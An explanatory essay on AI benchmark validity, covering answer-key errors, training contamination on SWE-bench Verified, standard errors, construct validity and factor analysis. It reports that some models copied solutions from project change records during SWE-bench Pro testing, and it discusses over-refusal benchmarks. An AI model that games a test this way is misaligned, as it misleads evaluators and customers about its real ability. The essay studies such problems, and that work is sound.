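Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post by a digital agency that lists Epoch among its sources, reports that the correction raised all the scores and left the rankings mostly unchanged. If so, anyone who had cited the old scores to show how far AI was from research mathematics overstated the gap, because mistakes in the answer key had lowered those scores.

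*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for item-by-item data, which would help outsiders find such mistakes without solving the problems themselves. For example, an item that weak models get right and strong models get wrong is worth rechecking. The paper presents a public collection for this kind of analysis, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

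### Evidence that models had seen the answers

The bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and their original fixes are on the public web. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

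OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the original fix and had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. A separate check looked for cases in which GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models reproduced details that they could hardly have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the exact code of the fix.

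This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the items, but much weaker evidence of how far contamination raised their scores, which OpenAI doesn't estimate. The published examples don't establish OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed" to it in training, though that conclusion may be true.

A common way to estimate the effect of contamination is to write new items of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Bean and colleagues mention that models do significantly worse on new items resembling those in GSM8K, and think contamination is the likely reason. But the new items may also be slightly harder. A comparison is more convincing if people find the old and new items equally hard, or if models trained before the old items were published show no drop.

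Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

The usual protection is to keep items private, as Epoch does with all but 12 FrontierMath problems. But then outsiders can't check the answer key and have to rely on the owner to find the errors.

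### How high an honest solver could score

The 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified allow a rough check on very high scores. If their tests rejected every correct answer, a model that fixed every bug as described, without having memorized the original fixes, would pass only the other 418 of the 500 problems, or about 84%. The best score before the audit, 80.9%, was already close to that limit, so slow progress on the benchmark was poor evidence that coding models had stopped improving.

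A model that scored 90% would have passed 450 problems, including at least 32 of the flawed ones. In each of those, it would have met a requirement it was never told about, and the obvious explanation is that it remembered the original fix.

The assumption behind this calculation is too strong, though. OpenAI describes the flawed problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable. It chose them because o3 did not solve them consistently, which means o3 may have solved some in certain runs. A good programmer might also guess the name "get_annotation" from the way the rest of the code is written. If the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved all belong to the 82, and an honest solver could also have solved them, the limit rises to 449 problems, or about 90%. A score above 84% is therefore a reason to examine which flawed problems the model passed and how, but it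 doesn't prove that the model memorised the answers.

For SWE-bench Pro the same calculation gives a limit of about 70%, and OpenAI reports that leading models have reached 80.3%. This is even less conclusive evidence of memorization, because many of the faulty tasks have tests that are too lenient, and a model can pass those without remembering anything. Lenient tests can also inflate scores below the limit.

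### How far a score could vary by chance

Even with a perfect answer key, a model's score depends on which items happened to go into the benchmark. The standard error estimates how much. If a model gets a proportion p of n items right, and the items are a random sample of those that could have been there, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The corrected Tier 4 has 43 items, so a score of 50% on it has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/43), or 7.6 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side of the score, here roughly 35% to 65%, contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 points and the range is roughly 76% to 84%.

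| Score | 43 items | 500 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.6 points | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 80% | 6.1 points | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% | 3.3 points | 1.0 point | 0.7 points |

The item count should be the number of items the evaluator actually scored. Epoch normally reports FrontierMath results for the private problems only (41 in Tier 4), and it runs 484 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified.

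To compare two models, we need the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the two results are independent, this is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, it is 2.6 points. The gain of 6.0 points is more than twice that, so chance in the choice of items is unlikely to explain it. By this calculation, a gain of two points could easily be due to chance. Since both models answer the same items, comparing them item by item is usually more precise, but this requires the result for each item, which evaluators often don't publish.

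The formula generally makes scores look more certain than they are. It assumes that the items are independent, but all 500 items in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, and a model that works well with one project's code will tend to do well on every item from that project. The formula is also unreliable for scores near the maximum. It gives a standard error of zero for a score of 43 out of 43, although a model with a true success rate of 93% would get that score about one time in 23.

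Above all, a standard error does not reflect mistakes in the benchmark. Under the earlier assumption, the 82 flawed problems would lower a perfect solver's score by 16 points, about nine times the standard error of an 80% score. Adding more items of the same quality would shrink the standard error but not the 16-point loss.

### Moritz Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts most of the usual criticisms of them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he argues that they worked anyway, because rankings hold up where absolute scores don't. His evidence comes mostly from image classification. For example, ImageNet rankings tend to hold on other datasets, a pattern Freiesleben and Zezulka also rely on. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet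 in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

A benchmark with a bad answer key can still rank models correctly. If the faulty items lower every model's score by about the same number of points, all the scores are too low but the order doesn't change. That fits the report that FrontierMath's rankings stayed broadly intact after the correction. The ranking becomes unreliable when a fault helps some models more than others, as contamination does.

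Hardt recognises this problem. The ImageNet-era models he describes trained on the same data, whereas language models train on huge amounts of web text that evaluators can neither see nor control, so a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when they aim at similar skills. It proposes giving every model the same extra training on material for the task before testing it. In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Agreement between rankings improved on every benchmark, and disagreements within a family of models almost disappeared.

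So Hardt's defence has good support for image classifiers, but for language models it depends on giving every model the same further training before testing, which ordinary leaderboards don't do. Outsiders often can't do this with a commercial model, because they would need its maker's permission. Even when they can, the results show which model does best after that training, and a customer who will use a model as it comes may care more about how well it does without it.

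Hardt also worries about leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking. On some popular ones, adding weak models can change the order at the top, even though the leading models haven't changed. Differences in the harness can also change the order if each developer reports its own results. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch's finding that the choice of harness alone moved one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points.

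## Testing whether a score measures the capability it names

A benchmark can have a correct answer key, fresh items and a small standard error, and still measure something other than the quality in its title. For example, a test of social bias might mostly reward careful reading. Evaluators can check for this by reading the items, or by comparing the scores of many models on many benchmarks to see which benchmarks rank the models in a similar order. Benchmark makers often leave this work to others. Only about half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity.

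### Convergence and discrimination in a small example

Suppose five models take four tests. Two are tests of reasoning, and two are tests of refusal, meaning how reliably a model declines harmful requests. For each quality, one test is multiple choice and the other requires written answers. This invented table gives each model's rank on each test, where 1 is best.

| Model | Reasoning, multiple choice | Reasoning, written | Refusal, multiple choice | Refusal, written |
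|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated ones give something near 0. The two reasoning tests differ only in that B and C swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

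The next table gives the correlation for each of the six pairs of the four tests, first for the five models above and then for two other invented cases in which the tests' names are misleading.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Names fit | Format dominates | General ability dominates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasoning tests | Quality | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Both refusal tests | Quality | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
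| Both multiple-choice tests | Format | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Both written tests | Format | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, written refusal | Neither | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Written reasoning, multiple-choice refusal | Neither | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Campbell and Fiske's method, which measures each of several traits in the same several ways, amounts to comparing the rows of this table. If the tests measure the qualities they name, tests of the same quality agree (convergence) and agree much more than tests of different qualities (discrimination). If format dominates, a model's rank depends mostly on how well it handles multiple choice or writing. If general ability dominates, the two reasoning tests agree closely, so they would seem valid to anyone who checked only those two. However, they agree about as closely with the refusal tests.

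Even when the names seem to fit, the correlations show only that the reasoning tests share something the refusal tests lack, which could be vocabulary. Five models are also far too few, because two unrelated tests would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about one time in 24 if every ordering of the models were equally likely.

### Safety benchmarks that disagree and capability benchmarks that all agree

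Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made this kind of comparison with 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the quality their makers claimed to measure, then compared how the models ranked.

The analysis excluded eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, and rankings on the other four depended on whether a model's answer had the expected form. One of these, bAbI, includes questions about how to get from one room to another. Models were told to answer in one word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two, such as "west north", and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

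Among the remaining 48, safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of capability benchmarks with the same label. For refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model that ranks high on one bias benchmark may rank anywhere on another.

Sound benchmarks can agree only weakly, because a construct may have several parts. Desai and colleagues compare this to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. One of their two privacy benchmarks compares a model's judgements of how sensitive information is with people's, while the other counts how often the model gives away email addresses. A model could do well on one and badly on the other even if both benchmarks are sound. But in that case neither score supports a claim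 about "privacy" in general, and a developer or critic who reports only one should name the part it covers.

Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and comprehension agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks of the same capability did. Only the summarisation benchmarks were distinct from the rest. The scores therefore give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate capabilities, at least as these benchmarks measure them. Anyone claiming that a model reasons, and doesn't merely know a lot, needs evidence other than a high score.

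The sample includes none of the strongest models of 2026. However, Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and later ones, and eight of their nine main results held in both groups. The ninth was in the same direction but less certain with half as many models.

### Checking the pattern item by item

Rankings ignore which items each model got right. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, uses this information. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives the probability that model m answers item i correctly as

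P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θₘ is the model's level on some hidden trait and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. A model one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. A statistician who has only the right and wrong answers looks for the values of θ and b that fit them best.

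To test whether two benchmarks measure different things, Desai and colleagues pooled the benchmarks' items and hid a fifth of the answers. They then fitted the formula twice, once with a single trait level per model and once with a separate level for each benchmark. If the benchmarks do measure different things, separate levels should predict the hidden answers better. They scored the predictions by the chance that a right answer had received a higher predicted probability than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

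Separate levels improved this figure by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. So two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other slightly more than reasoning benchmarks differed from knowledge benchmarks. For pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label, the average improvement was 0.032, which fits the weak agreement in their rankings.

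The formula assumes that each benchmark measures one quality and that all its items separate strong models from weak ones equally well. Desai and colleagues doubt this holds for every benchmark, and treat a poor result as a reason to look more closely. The two methods conflicted in a few cases. For example, the bias benchmark CALM and the reasoning benchmark EntityMatching had a fairly high rank correlation of 0.57, but using separate levels improved predictions for that pair by 0.063, far more than usual for a safety benchmark paired with a capability benchmark.

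The two groups that differed most were refusal and over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. Separate levels for these groups improved predictions by 0.062, and the average rank correlation between them was −0.42. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch a fault that refusal benchmarks miss, and the results suggest that they succeeded. But a single tendency to refuse would also produce a negative correlation, because it would raise a model's refusal score and lower its over-refusal score.

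### How much the scoring format matters

Desai and colleagues also examined whether benchmarks agree because they share a format. The formats were multiple choice, written answers that a program checks against a key, and written answers that another language model marks. Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did, with estimated coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

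It is hard to tell from this comparison whether refusal benchmarks resemble one another because they test refusal or because a language model marks them. A language model marks all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests. This is evidence that format matters, but it comes from only one benchmark.

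The bias benchmarks provide better evidence, because several of them report separate scores for gender and race. Models' ranks for gender correlated much more strongly with their ranks for race on the same benchmark than with their ranks for gender on other benchmarks, by an average of 0.72. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the ranks for gender should have been similar across benchmarks. Two scores from the same benchmark are therefore weak confirmation of each other, even if they have different names.

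### What BBQ accuracy measures

BBQ is a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", which is correct because the passage doesn't include that information. A model might choose John because it associates strength with men, or because it reasons poorly and assumes that one of the names must be right.

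Burnell and colleagues had earlier found that BBQ accuracy correlated with scores on reasoning tests. To check this, Desai and colleagues took BBQ's average absolute correlation with reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average absolute correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. They calculated the interval by resampling whole families of models, since models from the same family tend to score alike.

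The same calculation can also support a benchmark's label. For the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, the differences were between −0.62 and −0.52, so its rankings were much closer to those of other over-refusal benchmarks than to those of any capability group.

The safer conclusion from the BBQ result is that accuracy on the test reflects both bias and skill at reading and reasoning, so a better score may come from more skill alone. The result does not show that BBQ measures only reasoning. Other bias benchmarks agree so little with one another that any test that depends somewhat on general ability might correlate more strongly with reasoning than with those benchmarks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing correlations.

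Suppose two models each answer 80% of the gym-type questions correctly. When the first is wrong, it always picks the person who fits the stereotype, while the second picks either person equally often. Only the first shows a consistent bias, but their accuracy is the same. BBQ has a separate bias score, which developers report less often. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ was the only bias result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That accuracy figure, whether high or low, is weak evidence of whether a model is biased.

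Another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, seems to have the reverse problem. A model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education, race and gender, and it scores worse if its predictions differ more between groups. A model that has learned more about existing inequality may therefore look more biased. The benchmark's rankings correlate negatively with those of knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation is stronger than its correlation with other bias benchmarks. If more capable models tend to look fairer on BBQ and less fair on DecodingTrust-Fair, that may partly explain why bias benchmarks disagree.

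### Factor analysis and the economic benchmarks

Pairwise comparisons become unwieldy when there are many benchmarks. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for intelligence tests, looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for all the correlations at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation as

x = Lf + e

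where x is the list of one model's benchmark scores and f is its levels on the hidden factors. L contains the loadings, which are the weights that connect each factor to each benchmark, and e is whatever is peculiar to each benchmark, including error. If there is only one factor and all the quantities are on a standard scale, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would produce a correlation of 0.72. The analyst works in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings.

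Researchers name each factor after looking at which benchmarks load heavily on it, so a factor called "reasoning" needs as much justification as a benchmark called "reasoning". They also have to decide how many factors to keep. One common method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor would in random data of the same size.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used these methods to examine four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. In one of them, GDPval, judges compare models' work on professional tasks. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as a level of reasoning effort. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all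 twelve benchmarks.

Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The first factor accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of total variance (one per benchmark), well above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second accounted for 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

Zhu also extracted three factors as an exploratory step, although the rule did not support it. After an adjustment for release date, the four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. This is weak evidence that the factor is specifically economic, because AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge, had a loading of 0.69 on it, higher than two of the four economic benchmarks.

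In a second test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks, first using their simple average and then using three factors. With ridge regression, which adds up weighted inputs while keeping the weights small, the average explained 77.1% of the variation in economic scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

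A single index therefore leaves out some useful information, but the gain from using three factors is not evidence of a separate economic capability. Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a stricter test.

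The result also depends on the statistical method. The three factors also did better with elastic net, another linear method, but the single index did better with random forests and gradient boosting, which repeatedly split the data into groups. These two methods predicted economic scores less accurately overall, which is a reason to put more weight on the linear results. But Zhu's plan had not specified a method for this comparison, and a finding that holds with only some reasonable methods warrants less confidence than the interval alone would justify.

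These tests give little support to citing an economic benchmark as evidence of a distinct capability for paid work. They found no separate factor, but one could still exist, because 96 configurations is a small sample for this purpose. Correlations among benchmarks also don't show how well any of them predicts real work.

### What a general factor across models could mean

A general factor is one on which nearly every test loads. Psychologists have found one in human test scores since 1904, and some explain it as general intelligence. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor in the scores of 591 language models and named it "Artificial General Ability". It accounted for 65.6% of the variation in the models' benchmark results. The first of the three factors Zhu extracted accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

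Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflects scale, since larger models do better at almost everything. Across 4,395 openly available models scored on 19 kinds of task from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict a model's score from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), subtracted the prediction from the actual score, and correlated what remained. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

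Scale therefore explains some of the agreement but leaves a good deal unexplained. Kearns nevertheless concludes, mainly from a comparison of statistical models, that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. A model that included size, and also adjusted the scores for guessing and for the limits at 0% and 100%, produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

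However, Kearns also tried the rescaling without including size, and the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling itself broke up the dominant factor, so this comparison doesn't show that the factor merely reflected size. Rescaling doesn't always have this effect. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to the leaderboard data, the first factor's share rose to 91.8%. Kearns's full model predicted scores on held-out tasks with less error on average than a rival method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637).

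Companies rarely publish parameter counts for their newest commercial models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in models' levels on the first factor. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark cut the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The interval for this change ran from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, so the data are compatible with no drop.

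These adjustments can also remove too much. Later models score higher partly because they are better. If larger models reason better because they are larger, subtracting the effect of size from their scores also removes some of the effect of their reasoning ability. An adjusted score can help a customer choose between models released in the same month, but it would be a misleading estimate of how far AI has advanced.

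Shared training could also produce a general factor. Developers train on much of the same web text, and when a company improves its methods, its models usually get better at mathematics, coding and general knowledge at the same time. Similarly, schools with more money may have both better physics results and better choirs. The two would correlate across schools, but that wouldn't show that physics and singing depend on one ability in each pupil.

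The same caution applies to low correlations. If every model could do arithmetic perfectly, arithmetic scores would not vary and so could not correlate with anything, even if all the models used arithmetic constantly in other tasks. Correlations across models describe how the models differ, so a capability that all of them share equally doesn't show up in the correlations.

A claim that a single capability explains a model's success on many benchmarks therefore needs a different kind of evidence, such as the effects of changing the model. If extra training in arithmetic alone also improved a model's legal reasoning, that would be some reason to think the two share a basis. Kearns suggests going further and altering the circuits inside a model that researchers have linked to a capability.

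## Inferring ability from success and inability from failure

Even a test of the right capability records only a model's performance on one occasion, whereas claims about capability concern its competence, or what it is able to do. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in linguistics in 1965 to separate what speakers know about their language from the mistakes they make when they are tired, distracted or halfway through a very long sentence.

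A test score can overstate or understate ability. A student who copies her neighbour's answers may pass an exam without knowing the subject, while one who knows it may panic and fail. Psychologists who test people look for both errors. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), which gives a similar pair of examples, criticizes AI researchers for almost always guarding against only one. Researchers check whether a high score came from a shortcut, but often take a low score as proof that the model lacks the ability.

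Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Some machine mistakes that look very strange to us may reflect a deep difference in ability or only a superficial one. The usual way to find out which is to change the test and see whether the score changes.

### Obstacles that can hide an ability

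Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe two mistakes people make when judging models by human standards. "Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test of it, when something else may have caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means assuming that a model lacks an ability because it succeeds by a different method from ours. A model that adds numbers by an unusual but general method can add, whereas one that looks up sums in an enormous memorised table can't, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table.

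A model may fail a test because of how the test asks for the answer. To test whether a model has learned that "Every child has studied" is better English than "Every child have studied", an evaluator can ask it which sentence is better. Language models work by assigning probabilities to words, so the evaluator can instead check which sentence the model gives the higher probability. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared these methods on six models and found that measuring probabilities directly generally gave similar or better results. A model that answers questions about grammar badly may therefore still have learned the rule. Outsiders often can't check, because companies restrict access to the probabilities.

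Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and who had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With only a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

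Finally, one process inside a model may interfere with another. Researchers trained a network on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic we use with clocks. The network developed a general method, but its memorised answers kept causing mistakes on new sums until further training removed those answers.

The linguist Roni Katzir argues instead that a model's failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy report that he asked ChatGPT to compare two English sentences and concluded that language models are "poor theories of human linguistic cognition". One reason to agree is that people have limits of memory and attention separate from their knowledge of grammar, whereas models presumably have no such separation. Millière and Rathkopf accept this about models but reply that other factors can still keep a model from showing its competence. The glow-stick example supports them, since the same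 model went from wrong to right on the same sentence. It doesn't refute Katzir's claim about human language, though, because a model could follow every rule of English and still be a poor theory of how people learn those rules.

Researchers can also excuse too many failures. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that researchers can blame performance limits merely to protect a theory, and that independent evidence for such limits is rare even in studies of people. Anyone who excuses a model's failure should name the obstacle and show that removing it raises the score, just as anyone who dismisses a success should identify the shortcut and show that the score falls when it is blocked.

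### A model that succeeds with only one prompt

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It is harder to decide what counts as trying for a model than for a person, especially when the model succeeds only with a particular prompt.

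Suppose a model solves 15% of a set of maths problems when the prompt contains only the problem, and 90% when the prompt adds "work through this step by step". The added words give no information about the problems and only get the model to write out its working, so it is reasonable to conclude from the 90% that the model can solve such problems. If the prompt had instead included the solution to a nearly identical problem, the 90% would show only that the model can adapt a worked example. If an evaluator had tested ten thousand prompts and kept the best, that prompt's score might be due to luck or to a hint that happened to fit those problems. The evaluator would have to try the prompt on new problems to find out.

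The 15% still matters because a customer who doesn't tell the model to work step by step will get a wrong answer 85% of the time. It would be accurate to report that the model can solve these problems when given that instruction but usually fails without it.

A claim that a model can do a task "reliably" should also specify a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of success is above a chosen minimum, which excludes lucky guesses. The right minimum depends on the use. One success in twenty is useless for filing tax returns, but may be enough for finding a mathematical proof if a program can check every attempt.

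### Changing the wording and the details

Evaluators can look for shortcuts by changing parts of a problem that shouldn't affect its difficulty. In the problem about Beth's cookies, they might change the numbers, rename Beth or mention the colour of her oven. A model that has learned the method should do about as well as before, but one that has memorised the problem should do worse.

Millière and Buckner describe a well-known case. Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 stories that psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs, and GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories. Models did much worse on the changed versions, even though answering correctly still required inferring a false belief.

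*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) collects results of this kind and argues that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to general cognitive ability. In one study it cites, GPT-4 scored zero on two of five versions of a false-belief task and nearly 100% on slightly different versions. In others, irrelevant information reduced ChatGPT's performance on arithmetic problems by 70%, and rewording questions changed 20% to 40% of its answers. Reordering multiple-choice options changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

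These results are good evidence that the models of the time often relied on shortcuts. Some of Fodor's other arguments are weaker. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, models scored about the same on the hardest questions as on easier ones, while the gap between human experts and non-experts was much wider on the hardest questions. Fodor infers that models probably answer differently from people, and suspects they use superficial tricks. The first inference is reasonable, but a method that differs from people's isn't necessarily superficial.

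Fodor's evidence is now mainly of historical interest, because most of it comes from models that developers have since replaced. Later models do better, though not on everything. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of familiar puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 89 of them (60%), and GPT-4o, which doesn't, solved 44 (30%). o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o failed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 failed. Longer reasoning probably explains much of this difference, although the two models' training also differed.

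*BrainBench* (2026) gave trick questions to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On questions full of irrelevant details, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 93%, against 40% for the older GPT-4o Mini. Questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint were harder, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%. On questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-4o Mini came first with 73% and GPT-5.4 came last with 47%, even with extended thinking. If each model gave only 15 answers per question type, which would fit these percentages, the gap on negations and exceptions is four answers and could easily be due to chance, but the gap on irrelevant details is eight. Irrelevant details may therefore confuse a 2026 model less than they confused ChatGPT, but trick questions can still cause trouble.

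A good experiment also has to separate the effect of new wording from ordinary variation in a model's answers. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) does this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. It pairs each of 300 images with eight levels of instruction and three paraphrases, and repeats every combination 16 times to show how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. It also tests both models with thinking on and off. When thinking was available, Haiku used it in 99% of calls but Sonnet used it in only 31%, so it would be easy to underestimate any effect of thinking on Sonnet's scores.

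Altered test items may be harder than the originals, as may the new items that researchers write to check for contamination. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places.) Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Giving the models that tool is a fair test of this reply. If they then do well, the trouble was probably counting, and if they don't, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

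### Giving people and models the same conditions

Comparisons with people can mislead if the people get more help. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the task. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

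It is also unfair to compare a machine with an imaginary person who never makes mistakes. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". Treating a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 as typical of people is an example.

### Looking inside the model

Sometimes no change to the test items will show whether a model used a general method, so researchers examine its internal states. In one technique, called probing, they train a second program to predict something from those states, such as where a character in a story believes her keys are. If the program predicts this well, the states contain the information, but the model may not be using it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but that doesn't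 mean the pond represents the word.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something. The state carries information about the thing, the system can use that information, using it lets the system behave consistently when circumstances change a little, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto meets all four conditions for someone who uses it to find their way. The map also carries information about the printer's ink, but this plays no part in the navigation, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

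Researchers can test whether a state is part of the mechanism by altering it. In the story about the keys, they could change the state that seems to stand for "on the table" into the one for "in the drawer", and see whether the model answers that the character will look in the drawer. If this worked across many stories, it would be much better evidence that the model keeps track of beliefs than a high score on the original test. However, this method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

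### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made larger or smaller. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell and then collapsed to almost zero. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they mostly had plenty of room to write more. The paper concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

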